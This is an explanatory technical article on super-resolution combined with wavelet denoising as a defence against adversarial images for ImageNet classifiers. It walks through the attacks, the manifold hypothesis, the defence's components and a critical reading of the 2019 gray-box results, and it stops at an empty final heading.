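# Super-resolution as a defence against adversarial images: building it, testing it and analysing it as a projection onto natural images

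## How adversarial images fool classifiers and why super-resolution might help

An adversarial image is a picture altered by a small, deliberately computed amount so that an image classifier mislabels it. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep networks, and found that a change computed against one network can also fool another trained on different pictures. Many later defences try to clean the image before it reaches the classifier, an approach called purification. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed cleaning images with a super-resolution network, a neural network that turns a small photograph into a larger and sharper one. The theory is that a network trained to produce photographs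 will turn an altered image back into something like a photograph, which the classifier can then label correctly.

### Many small changes that add up

To a classifier, an image x is a list of n numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. If the classifier C labels x correctly, an adversarial version of x is

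x_adv = x + ρ, where ‖ρ‖ ≤ ε and C(x_adv) ≠ C(x).

Here ρ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of ρ. The most common is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image, so ε = 8 means that no value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. Papers that rescale pixels to between 0 and 1 write the same budget as 8/255. Some attacks use the ℓ2 norm instead, which is the Euclidean length of ρ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label.

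The simplest way to find ρ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It needs the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label y, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack takes one step of size ε in that direction everywhere at once:

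x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

(The prose in Mustafa and colleagues has the step running against the gradient. Their formula, correctly, runs with it.)

A toy classifier shows why this works. It computes a score s = w·x + b, with one weight per pixel value plus a constant, and labels the image "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores +10, and every weight has magnitude 0.0001, some positive and some negative. The loss rises as the score falls, so with ε = 2 the attack subtracts 2 from every pixel value with a positive weight and adds 2 to every pixel value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002, but all 150,528 changes together lower it by about 30. The score drops from +10 to about −20, and the label becomes "dog". In general the score moves by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and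 n is the number of pixel values, so for a fixed ε the change grows with n.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 2, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical net change in the score is 0.0002 × √150,528, or about 0.08. The adversarial perturbation is harmful because it is aligned with the weights. It may therefore be enough for a defence to disrupt that alignment without removing the perturbation.

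The effect is just as large on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. One FGSM step that changed each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, although a person could still read the digits easily.

Deep networks are not linear, and it is disputed how far this argument applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many linear pieces of the network, whereas the argument assumes only one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, which would be odd if the network were close to linear around the image. The evidence for the dependence on the number of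 pixels is stronger. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same high-resolution pictures to a range of sizes and found, across several network designs, that adversarial versions get easier to construct as resolution rises. They leave open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry or in the networks.

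### The attacks that defences face

Most of the attacks in the literature on purification are refinements of FGSM or searches for the smallest change that works.

- The iterative method (I-FGSM) repeats the sign step many times at a smaller step size, clipping the image after each step so that it stays within the budget; projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, often from a random starting point.
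- The momentum method (MI-FGSM) steps along a decaying sum of past gradients instead of the latest one alone, which steadies the direction and helps the search escape local maxima.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty, which stops falling once a wrong class outscores the right one by a margin the attacker chooses.
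- The input-diversity method (DI²FGSM, or MDI²FGSM with momentum added) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing gradients, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

These differences affect how to interpret a defence's results. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, as does C&W when its margin is small, so any slight disturbance may push the image back. A high score against these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence does more than slightly disturb the image. The input-diversity attacks are a harder test for super-resolution because their perturbations are designed to survive resizing, and super-resolution resizes the image.

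### The manifold assumption and the off-manifold hypothesis

Almost every possible list of 150,528 pixel values looks like static. Photographs are a tiny, highly structured subset in which neighbouring pixels tend to match and edges tend to continue. The manifold assumption is that natural images lie on or near a set, the natural image manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel arrays. Salvatore and colleagues computed the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of images varies appreciably, for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It was about 20 for the photographs in a single class.

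The off-manifold hypothesis is the stronger claim that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off this set, into a region where the classifier had no training data and its predictions are unreliable. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) give the intuition that the perturbation does not meaningfully change what the picture shows, so it must move the image away from the set of real pictures.

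Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) explain in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* why this would help a defender. If each class has its own manifold, the manifolds do not touch, and the classifier is right at every point on them, then any image it gets wrong must lie off the manifolds. Moving that image to the nearest manifold point should restore the right label. The argument depends mainly on two premises, that the classifier is right everywhere on the manifolds, which no real classifier is, and that the nearest manifold point belongs to the class the image started from.

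Mustafa and colleagues go too far in describing perturbed images as "known" to lie off the manifold. The claim is very hard to test on photographs because, as *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out, nobody has the true manifold to compare against. Researchers have had to use learned approximations or artificial data. The same paper recounts an experiment in which Stutz, Hein and Schiele approximated the manifold with generative models and found that most adversarial images left it. They also found adversarial images on the manifold, which is why Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis cannot be the full explanation. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), the Stutz team regards those cases as ordinary generalisation errors.

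Other work supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a data set whose manifold they knew exactly, because every point lay on a high-dimensional sphere. Their attack moved a point to raise the loss, rescaled it back onto the sphere after each step, and still found errors. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated the manifold of real image data in two ways and reported that attacks confined to it succeeded more often than attacks that left it. A survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), made the stronger claim that there was no evidence for the hypothesis.

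Standard attacks probably push images off the manifold most of the time, because there is so much more room off it than on it. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the inputs a standard ImageNet network confidently assigns to one class span more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of that class span about 20. Misclassified inputs are therefore close by in nearly every direction. However, an attacker who needs to stay on the manifold may well be able to, and returning images to the manifold would not stop that attacker.

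### What a super-resolution network learns

Training a super-resolution network takes only a collection of good photographs. Software shrinks each photograph y by the scale factor, for example to half its width and height for ×2, and the network M receives the shrunken copy D(y) as input and the original as the answer it should have given. Training adjusts the network to minimise

the average of ℓ(M(D(y)), y) over all photographs y,

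where ℓ measures the mismatch between output and original. A pixel loss compares the two images value by value. A perceptual loss compares them through the internal features of another network, and often adds a second penalty from a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Mustafa and colleagues mainly use EDSR, a network trained on the high-resolution photographs of a data set named DIV2K, and also test SRGAN, which comes from the perceptual family.

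Shrinking an image destroys information, so many different large images shrink to the same small one. A super-resolution network can do well only by filling in the missing detail the way photographs usually have it, with sharp edges and plausible texture, so we expect its outputs to look natural. We expect this more with perceptual losses than with pixel losses, because a network that minimises pixel error tends to average the plausible answers, and an average of several photographs is usually a little blurred.

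It is less certain that super-resolution therefore works as a defence. On its training inputs, a perfect network outputs a photograph that shrinks back to exactly the input. If an adversarial image is not a shrunken copy of any photograph, no such output exists. The network must either match the input and keep the perturbation, or produce a natural image and discard it. Standard training includes no adversarial images, so it does not determine which will happen, and only experiments can show which does.

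### The defence, and two kinds of attacker

The defence passes every incoming image, attacked or not, through a ready-made super-resolution network and gives the enlarged result to the unchanged classifier. The version by Mustafa and colleagues lightly denoises the image first.

How well this works depends above all on what the attacker knows. A gray-box attacker knows the classifier completely but knows nothing about the defence, and so looks for a ρ that raises the loss of C(x + ρ). Accuracy against this attacker measures how well the defence undoes perturbations that weren't designed to survive it. An adaptive white-box attacker knows both the classifier and the defence, and looks for a ρ that raises the loss of C(M(x + ρ)), using a method chosen to suit that particular defence. Accuracy here measures whether the combined system is any harder to fool than the classifier alone. This is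 the figure that counts for security, because a defence is fragile if it depends on attackers not knowing about it.

The names for these attackers are not standard. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) calls the gray-box attacker "oblivious". *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) calls the same attacker "blackbox" and reserves "graybox" for one who knows everything about the defence except its trained parameters.

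### Earlier attempts to return images to a learned manifold

MagNet, an earlier defence built on the same idea, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal images, it should reproduce them almost exactly and move altered images closer to them. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, MagNet kept accuracy above 99% against nine of ten attacks when the attacker did not know the defence's parameters. But when Meng and Chen ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against the autoencoder and the classifier together, every adversarial image got past the defence. They explained that a defence and a classifier together form another classifier, which can be attacked in the same way.

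*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the autoencoder with a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. For each input x, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖². It then passes G(z) to the classifier in place of x, so the classifier receives only images the generator can produce. The tests covered MNIST and a similar set of small clothing images, and later attacks got past the defence. *PixelDefend*, from the same year, used a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it to represent the manifold.

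Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, group the three together and judge that none had proved effective. They give two reasons, and both apply to super-resolution. Many adversarial images still look like normal data, so a projection has little to correct. The classifier behind the projection is also still vulnerable, so the attacker needs only an input that the projection will turn into an image the classifier gets wrong. Jang and colleagues add a problem specific to generators. If the classes occupy separate regions and the generator's random inputs come from a single connected region, the generator cannot reproduce the gaps between the classes. It will sometimes generate images that belong to no class, and the search for the closest match can return one of them.

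Mustafa and colleagues present super-resolution as a more practical method of this kind. Defences that re-create the whole image had been limited to small, low-resolution data sets, whereas a super-resolution network handles full-size photographs, comes already trained, and needs one pass instead of a search. However, it may remove less of the perturbation. Defense-GAN represents every image with a short list of numbers and loses whatever that list cannot express, which may include the perturbation. A super-resolution network has no such bottleneck, because it receives every pixel of the attacked image and returns four times as many.

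## Building the defence step by step

Mustafa and colleagues assembled their defence from existing parts: the wavelet denoiser of an earlier defence, a published super-resolution network and the unchanged classifier. *Trans-defense* (2025), a more recent denoising defence, groups super-resolution with the "model-agnostic" methods, which work on the image and not on the classifier. An incoming image goes through seven steps:

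1. Convert it from red, green and blue (RGB) to luminance and chrominance, meaning brightness and colour.
2. Apply a discrete wavelet transform to each channel.
3. Shrink the wavelet coefficients, using thresholds that a rule named BayesShrink sets.
4. Invert the wavelet transform.
5. Convert the result back to RGB.
6. Double its width and height with the super-resolution network EDSR.
7. Classify the enlarged image.

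The only settings to choose are the noise level σ, which controls step 3, and the scale factor in step 6. Mustafa and colleagues set σ to 0.04 and the scale factor to 2. They tested the components on Inception v3, a classifier that takes 299 by 299 pixel images. The first five steps keep that size, and the sixth produces a 598 by 598 image.

### Denoising with wavelets

The first five steps and the value of σ come from pixel deflection, a defence introduced by Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. It replaces about a hundred randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then uses wavelets to remove the added noise and some of the attack. Prakash and colleagues chose σ by searching on 300 images that they kept out of their tests. They tuned it for the complete pixel deflection defence, so 0.04 may not be the best value in front of a super-resolution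 network.

The colour conversion replaces the three RGB channels with a luminance channel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two chrominance channels, scaled versions of B − Y and R − Y. In a photograph the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, so the same edge appears in all three. After the conversion most of that edge is in Y, and the denoiser can treat brightness and colour separately.

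The wavelet transform then describes each channel by local sums and differences. With the simplest wavelet, which programmers call db1 or Haar, a square of four pixel values, a and b above c and d, becomes four coefficients:

- sum: (a + b + c + d)/2
- horizontal difference: (a − b + c − d)/2
- vertical difference: (a + b − c − d)/2
- diagonal difference: (a − b − c + d)/2

These four numbers determine the four pixels exactly, so the transform loses no information. Repeating it on the array of sums gives differences at coarser and coarser scales. All the differences of one kind at one scale form a sub-band.

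In a smooth patch of sky the differences are close to zero, while at an edge they are large. Random noise spreads over many small coefficients, as scikit-image's *Wavelet denoising*, a guide from a widely used image-processing library, explains. A denoiser can therefore remove much of the noise by reducing small coefficients, and most edges will survive. Hard thresholding sets every coefficient below a threshold T to zero and keeps the rest as they are. Soft thresholding, which this defence uses, also moves the rest towards zero by T:

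S(w) = sign(w) · max(|w| − T, 0).

BayesShrink computes a separate T for each sub-band:

T = σ²/σₓ, where σₓ = √(σᵧ² − σ²).

Here σ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise, σᵧ² is the average squared coefficient in the sub-band, and σₓ estimates how large the coefficients would be without noise. The subtraction works because the variances of independent signal and noise add. If σᵧ² is no larger than σ², the rule treats the sub-band as pure noise and sets all its coefficients to zero. Prakash and colleagues justify the threshold σ²/σₓ on the grounds that it is close to the one with the smallest expected squared error when the clean coefficients follow a generalised Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with adjustable tails.

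For example, a sub-band might have four coefficients, 0.21, −0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.04. The average of their squares is 0.01155 and σ² is 0.0016, so σₓ is √0.00995, or about 0.1, and T is 0.0016/0.1 = 0.016. Soft thresholding gives 0.194, −0.024, 0.004 and 0.

Suppose a quieter sub-band has the coefficients 0.05, −0.04, 0.04 and −0.05. Their average square is 0.00205, so σₓ is only about 0.021 and T rises to about 0.075. All four coefficients are smaller than T in magnitude, so they become zero. A coefficient of −0.04 therefore keeps more than half its size in a busy sub-band but is removed in a quiet one, where it is probably noise.

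Soft thresholding removes perturbations from smooth areas but leaves them on strong edges and textures, because it subtracts the same amount from a large coefficient whether or not it carries a perturbation. Suppose the coefficient of 0.21 in the example was 0.18 before the attack added 0.03. With T = 0.016, thresholding reduces the attacked coefficient to 0.194 and would have reduced the clean one to 0.164, so the difference is still 0.03.

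Prakash and colleagues compared several threshold rules, each applied after pixel deflection, on images that the classifier ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. Clean accuracy was 98.9% with BayesShrink and 96.1% with VisuShrink, which applies a single threshold of σ√(2 ln N) to an image of N pixels. For a 299 by 299 image with σ = 0.04, that threshold is about 0.19, twelve times the 0.016 in the first example, and it erases much real detail.

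Hard thresholding reduced clean accuracy to 39.5%. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to over-blurring. That is puzzling, because hard thresholding changes an image less than soft thresholding does at the same threshold. The threshold in that run was probably much higher.

### Differences between the algorithm and the released code

Anyone rebuilding the defence should check the pixel scale and the value of σ in the denoising script, *Wavelet Denoising* (2018) by Aamir Mustafa. The script first divides pixel values by 255, so σ = 0.04 corresponds to about 10 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, roughly the size of an FGSM perturbation with ε = 10. It lists five values of σ from 0 to 0.04, with smaller ones recommended for smaller perturbations, and is set to 0.01 as released. Using 0.01 instead of 0.04 would cut the threshold in the busy sub-band above by a factor of about 17. A defender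 does not know the size of the perturbation in advance, so testing with a single fixed σ is fairer than matching σ to each attack, which would make the defence look better than it is.

The script also saves the denoised image as a JPEG, and the super-resolution step in the code that Mustafa and colleagues released takes JPEG files as input. The published algorithm lists no compression step. JPEG compression discards fine detail and is itself a purification method. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, ResNet-50 labelled 20.0% of FGSM images correctly with no defence, 40.6% after wavelet denoising alone and 49.1% after JPEG compression alone. If the published experiments also used JPEG files, some of the gain credited to wavelets may come from the compression. Rerunning the tests with images saved in a lossless format would show whether it does.

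### Enlarging the image with EDSR

*Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution* (Lim, Son and colleagues, 2017) introduced EDSR, a convolutional network that won that year's main super-resolution competition. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, an array that records how strongly the filter responds at every position.

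The first layer turns the three colour channels into 256 feature maps. These pass through 32 residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

h_new = h + 0.1 · conv₂(ReLU(conv₁(h))).

Here h stands for the feature maps, conv₁ and conv₂ are convolutional layers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Lim and colleagues found it difficult to keep training stable with so many feature maps, and the factor of 0.1 keeps it stable. The network enlarges the feature maps only at the end. For a scale factor of 2, a convolutional layer computes four values per position in each feature map, and the network arranges them in a two-by-two square. A last layer turns the feature maps back into three colour channels.

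The main difference between EDSR and its predecessor, SRResNet, is that Lim and colleagues removed the batch normalisation from every block. Batch normalisation rescales the feature maps to a standard range. This helps networks that classify images, but super-resolution has to reproduce actual brightness and contrast, and Lim and colleagues argue that normalising makes the network less flexible in doing so. Removing it also cut memory use in training by about 40%, which let them train a larger network. EDSR has 43 million parameters, compared with 1.5 million for SRResNet.

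The super-resolution network was trained on 48-by-48-pixel patches from 800 DIV2K photographs, with the average absolute pixel difference as the loss. On Set5, a small standard test set, its ×2 enlargements had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of pixel error) of 38.11 decibels, compared with 33.66 for bicubic interpolation, an ordinary smooth enlargement. This corresponds to a mean squared error about 64% lower.

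Some networks called EDSR are a different size. *Super-Resolving Beyond Satellite Hardware Using Realistically Degraded Images* (2021), which applied ready-made EDSR networks to satellite pictures, used a version with 64 feature maps per layer. Reports of EDSR results should therefore specify the weights.

EDSR mostly adds sharp edges and fine texture to an image. How much it removes is harder to predict. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, so whatever the first layer picks up, including a perturbation, has a direct path through the whole network. The blocks can cancel a perturbation only if their corrections happen to oppose it.

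### Why the classifier accepts a larger image

Inception v3 was trained on images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the defence gives it images of 598 by 598. This works because the same convolutional filters can slide over a larger image, producing larger feature maps. The last convolutional layers of Inception v3 produce 2,048 feature maps of 8 by 8 values from a 299 by 299 image, and 2,048 maps of 17 by 17 from a 598 by 598 image.

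The next operation, global average pooling, replaces each feature map with its mean:

g_k = (1/HW) · (sum of all values in feature map k),

where H and W are the height and width of the map. The result is 2,048 numbers in either case, and the final layer, which has one weight per number for each class, works as before. Older designs such as VGG-16 have no such step. Its standard version places the values of its last feature maps in one list of 25,088 numbers, and a larger image would produce a longer list that the next layer could not take. For a classifier of that kind, the defender has to shrink the image again after super-resolution.

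The classifier may still do worse on the larger image. An object that was 100 pixels wide is now 200 pixels wide, while the filters still cover the same number of pixels. The training photographs show objects at many sizes, which helps, but larger scale factors make the image less like those photographs. Classification also takes about four times as much computation when the width and height double.

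### How much each part contributes

Mustafa and colleagues tested the two halves of the defence on Inception v3, separately and together. The table shows the share of attacked images that the model labelled correctly when the attacker was gray-box.

| Defence | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet denoising only | 76.3% | 32.7% |
| Super-resolution only | 95.6% | 73.3% |
| Both | 96.0% | 79.7% |

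Super-resolution provides most of the protection. Adding the denoiser gains only 0.4 points against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 6.4 points against FGSM, where it removes about a quarter of the errors that super-resolution leaves. The denoiser is worthwhile against large perturbations, but a user who expects only small ones could drop the first five steps and lose very little.

Denoising alone fails against FGSM, even though σ = 0.04 roughly matches the size of the perturbation. This is probably because soft thresholding leaves most of the perturbation in sub-bands with a lot of detail, where thresholds are low and coefficients are large. BayesShrink is also designed for random noise, whereas FGSM sets the sign of every change to mislead the classifier, so what remains can still do harm.

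Even this mild denoiser recovers three quarters of the images attacked with Carlini–Wagner, whose perturbations can stop just past the decision boundary. The figure depends heavily on the set-up. Prakash and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with other settings, and the same denoiser alone recovered 95.4% of their Carlini–Wagner images.

The denoiser only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. In the ResNet-50 tests, 1.3% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly lost their correct label after denoising alone, compared with 3.9% after JPEG compression. Mustafa and colleagues describe their complete defence as retaining the classifier's performance on clean images. Super-resolution has an advantage over most purification methods because blurring and compression remove detail that the classifier uses, while EDSR adds plausible detail back.

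### Choosing the super-resolution network

Mustafa and colleagues also tried SRResNet and SRGAN in place of EDSR. All three worked as defences, EDSR best. SRGAN has the same architecture as SRResNet but is trained with a perceptual loss. If the defence worked by returning images to the natural image manifold, SRGAN should have had an advantage, because it is the only one of the three trained directly to produce natural-looking images. EDSR's better result is weak evidence against the manifold explanation, because EDSR is nearly thirty times the size of SRResNet and nobody has separated the effects of size and training loss.

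Work on portrait photographs suggests that a better super-resolution network does not necessarily make a better defence, so EDSR's successors may not improve on it. Some people add faint perturbations to pictures of themselves so that image-editing and video-generating models produce poor results from them. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily super-resolution removes this protection. Here the attacker uses the purifier, but the technical problem is much the same.

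Sun and colleagues ran five restoration networks on portraits protected by one such method and measured how close each output came to the unprotected original. ESRGAN, a general-purpose network from 2018, came closest when compared pixel by pixel, at 31.09 decibels, and took 0.78 seconds per image. TVT, a 2025 network, reached 30.09 decibels and took 27.7 seconds. GFPGAN, which specialises in faces, did best on two measures of perceptual quality. Sun and colleagues conclude that networks that restore images better on standard benchmarks do not necessarily purify them better.

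The test used a subset of 100 faces and measured resemblance to the original, so it does not show which network would best restore a classifier's accuracy. It is still a good reason to choose the network by testing it on attacked images with the classifier in place, rather than by its rank on super-resolution benchmarks.

In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues found that super-resolution applied directly to a protected portrait often left part of the perturbation in place and sometimes added artefacts to the face. Their method therefore first compresses the face region and shrinks it to half size, which destroys much of the perturbation, and then enlarges it. The 2019 defence never shrinks the image and relies on light denoising to weaken the perturbation first.

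### The explanation its designers give

Mustafa and colleagues give two explanations for the gain, the first based on image frequencies. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies are edges and fine texture. They compare frequency spectra before and after super-resolution and observe that the network adds high-frequency detail. They argue that this detail helps to bring the image back to the natural image manifold and counteracts the perturbation.

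The spectra show added detail, but they do not show that the perturbation is gone. Any network trained to sharpen photographs would add such detail to clean and attacked images alike. Perturbations also have high-frequency content, which a sharpening network might amplify. The added detail may better explain why accuracy on clean images stays high than why attacks fail.

Their second piece of evidence is a comparison of the classifier's feature maps for a clean image, the attacked version and the version recovered by the defence. The attack produces strong responses where the clean image has none, and after super-resolution the feature maps look much more like the clean ones. This confirms that the defence changes what the classifier computes well before the final label. However, some recovery has to occur whenever a defence restores the right label, because the label depends on the last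 feature maps. A defence that worked purely by disturbing the alignment between the perturbation and the classifier's filters would produce similar feature maps. Enlargement alone could disturb that alignment, since it spreads each pixel's change over several pixels, so testing their explanation requires a comparison with ordinary interpolation at the same scale.

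## Measuring accuracy when the attacker does not know about the defence

Most of the evidence for super-resolution as a defence comes from gray-box tests, which have four steps:

1. Choose images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Compute an adversarial version of each one, using the classifier alone.
3. Pass the adversarial versions through the defence.
4. Classify the results and count how many get the right label.

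The attack ends before the defence starts, so researchers can test several defences on the same attacked images. Mustafa and colleagues compared five defences this way, scoring only the classifier's first choice among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### How the choice of images affects the scores

Mustafa and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, choosing for each classifier only those it already labelled correctly, because an image the classifier already gets wrong would count as a successful attack even if it were unaltered. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) follows the same rule, using 5,000 images that all its test networks classified correctly.

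Preselection is a fair way to compare defences, but it makes each of them look better than it would in use. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If a defence restores the right label to 92% of the attacked images in a preselected set, its accuracy on attacked images in general is about 0.92 × 76%, or 70%, plus the few images that ResNet-50 originally mislabelled and the defence happens to correct. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested other defences without preselecting, so those defences could be expected to score at most 76%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, records clean accuracy on the standard test set beside accuracy under attack, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

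The scores also include images that the attack never fooled. Mustafa and colleagues call their measure the destruction rate, a term they take from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The original definition is

d = (images the attack fooled and the transformation restored) / (images the attack fooled).

Mustafa and colleagues divide by all 5,000 images instead. Let A₀ be the accuracy on attacked images with no defence and A the accuracy with it. At most A₀ of the successes come from images that the attack never fooled, so

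d ≥ (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

For FGSM with ε = 10 on Inception v3, accuracy with no defence (A₀) is 30.5% and accuracy with super-resolution and denoising is 79.7%, so the defence corrected at least 70.8% of the misclassified images. The gap between accuracy and the share of images corrected is wider for Inception-ResNet v2, the third classifier in the study. JPEG compression raises its accuracy against the same attack by only 0.1 percentage points, from 53.6% to 53.7%.

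Keeping only the images on which the attack fooled the classifier also affects the result. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images, photographed the pages and classified the photographs. With randomly chosen images and ε = 16, photographing restored the correct classification for 40.4% of the images on which an iterative attack had succeeded. When they kept only images on which the attack had produced a confident wrong answer, the figure rose to 60.0%. For FGSM, the same selection lowered it from 12.5% to 5.1%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle adjustments, which the camera destroys. Each of these experiments used only about a hundred images.

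### The 2019 results

Mustafa and colleagues compared their defence with four others. Two of them, JPEG compression and pixel deflection, appeared in the previous section. The third, random resizing and padding, changes the image's size slightly and adds a border of zeros. The fourth combines two methods from Guo and colleagues. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, and total variance minimisation drops random pixels and finds the smoothest picture that fits the remaining pixels. The table gives the percentage of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly.

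| Defence | Clean | FGSM, ε = 10 | I-FGSM | C&W | DI²FGSM | MDI²FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30.5 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| JPEG compression | 96.0 | 48.8 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 97.3 | 53.2 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Quilting and variance minimisation | 96.2 | 54.6 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Pixel deflection | 91.9 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 57.6 | 21.9 |
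| Denoising and super-resolution | 97.0 | 79.7 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 67.9 | 31.7 |

Super-resolution recovers about 96% of images attacked with I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Its accuracy on clean images is 97.0%, so it makes almost as many errors without an attack. The defence undoes these four attacks too easily for them to show how strong it is.

Super-resolution's lead over pixel deflection depends on the classifier. On Inception v3, it leads by more than 20 points against FGSM at every step size. On ResNet-50, its lead against FGSM is 1.5 points at ε = 2 and 0.2 points at ε = 5, and pixel deflection is more accurate at ε = 10, at 66.8% to 64.9%. Against the other attacks on ResNet-50, super-resolution leads by between one and four points. The ResNet-50 results are much weaker than the "consistently" superior performance that Mustafa and colleagues report.

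Super-resolution's advantage on clean images is also small. It scores one point more than JPEG compression on Inception v3 and slightly less than random resizing.

Small perturbations may explain some of the high scores. Mustafa and colleagues report about 85% accuracy for quilting and variance minimisation against iterative attacks on ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues, who introduced both defences, tested them separately on the same type of classifier and got 30–40%, or roughly 40–53% of the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. They had deliberately scaled up the perturbations from attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, which in its basic form makes them as small as possible.

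Rankings also vary with the set-up. JPEG compression is the weakest of the five defences on most of these tests, but *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) reports a separate gray-box test on Inception v3 in which JPEG mostly matched or beat the other defences tested. Those included soft thresholding but not super-resolution.

### Why the strongest attacks are often the easiest to undo

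I-FGSM fools an undefended classifier much more often than FGSM does, yet every defence in the table works better against it. Xie and colleagues explain this as overfitting. An iterative attack adjusts the perturbation step by step to one network, so the perturbation often fails on other networks. In their tests with ε = 15, FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 64.6% of images and I-FGSM on 99.9%. The same attacked images fooled Inception v4 23.5% of the time for FGSM and 14.8% for I-FGSM. Putting a defence in front of the classifier has a similar effect to replacing the classifier, because the attack was adjusted to a slightly different system.

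FGSM's perturbations are cruder and harder for super-resolution to remove. Increasing the step size from ε = 2 to ε = 10 barely lowers the accuracy of undefended Inception v3, from 31.7% to 30.5%. With super-resolution, accuracy falls from 94.2% to 79.7%, so the larger perturbation is harder to remove.

Targeted attacks, which Mustafa and colleagues leave out as too weak, overfit even more. *MissClick* (2026) found the same pattern in models that take an image of a screen and choose where to click. JPEG compression and blurring each cut an untargeted attack's success rate on one such model from 75% to below 21%, and a targeted attack's to below 5%.

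The input-diversity attacks reduce overfitting by randomly resizing and padding the image, from 299 by 299 to 330 by 330, at about half of the steps. The random resizing defence uses the same operation, and its score on Inception v3 drops from 90.6% against I-FGSM to 7.0% against DI²FGSM. The attacker has in effect optimised against that defence, so the test is hardly gray-box for random resizing.

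Accuracy with super-resolution drops from 96.2% to 67.9% when the attack uses input diversity, meaning that the adversarial images are crafted on resized images, and to 31.7% when it also uses momentum. Momentum alone (MI-FGSM) leaves accuracy at 95.9%. Xie and colleagues found that momentum and input diversity were about equally helpful for fooling a different network, with success rates of 36.6% and 35.5% on Inception v4. The resizing in particular therefore seems to weaken super-resolution, which suggests that much of the defence's protection comes from the change of scale. In support of this, ordinary interpolation, without a network, recovers about 80% of Carlini–Wagner images in another of the 2019 tests.

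### Unselected images and other classifiers

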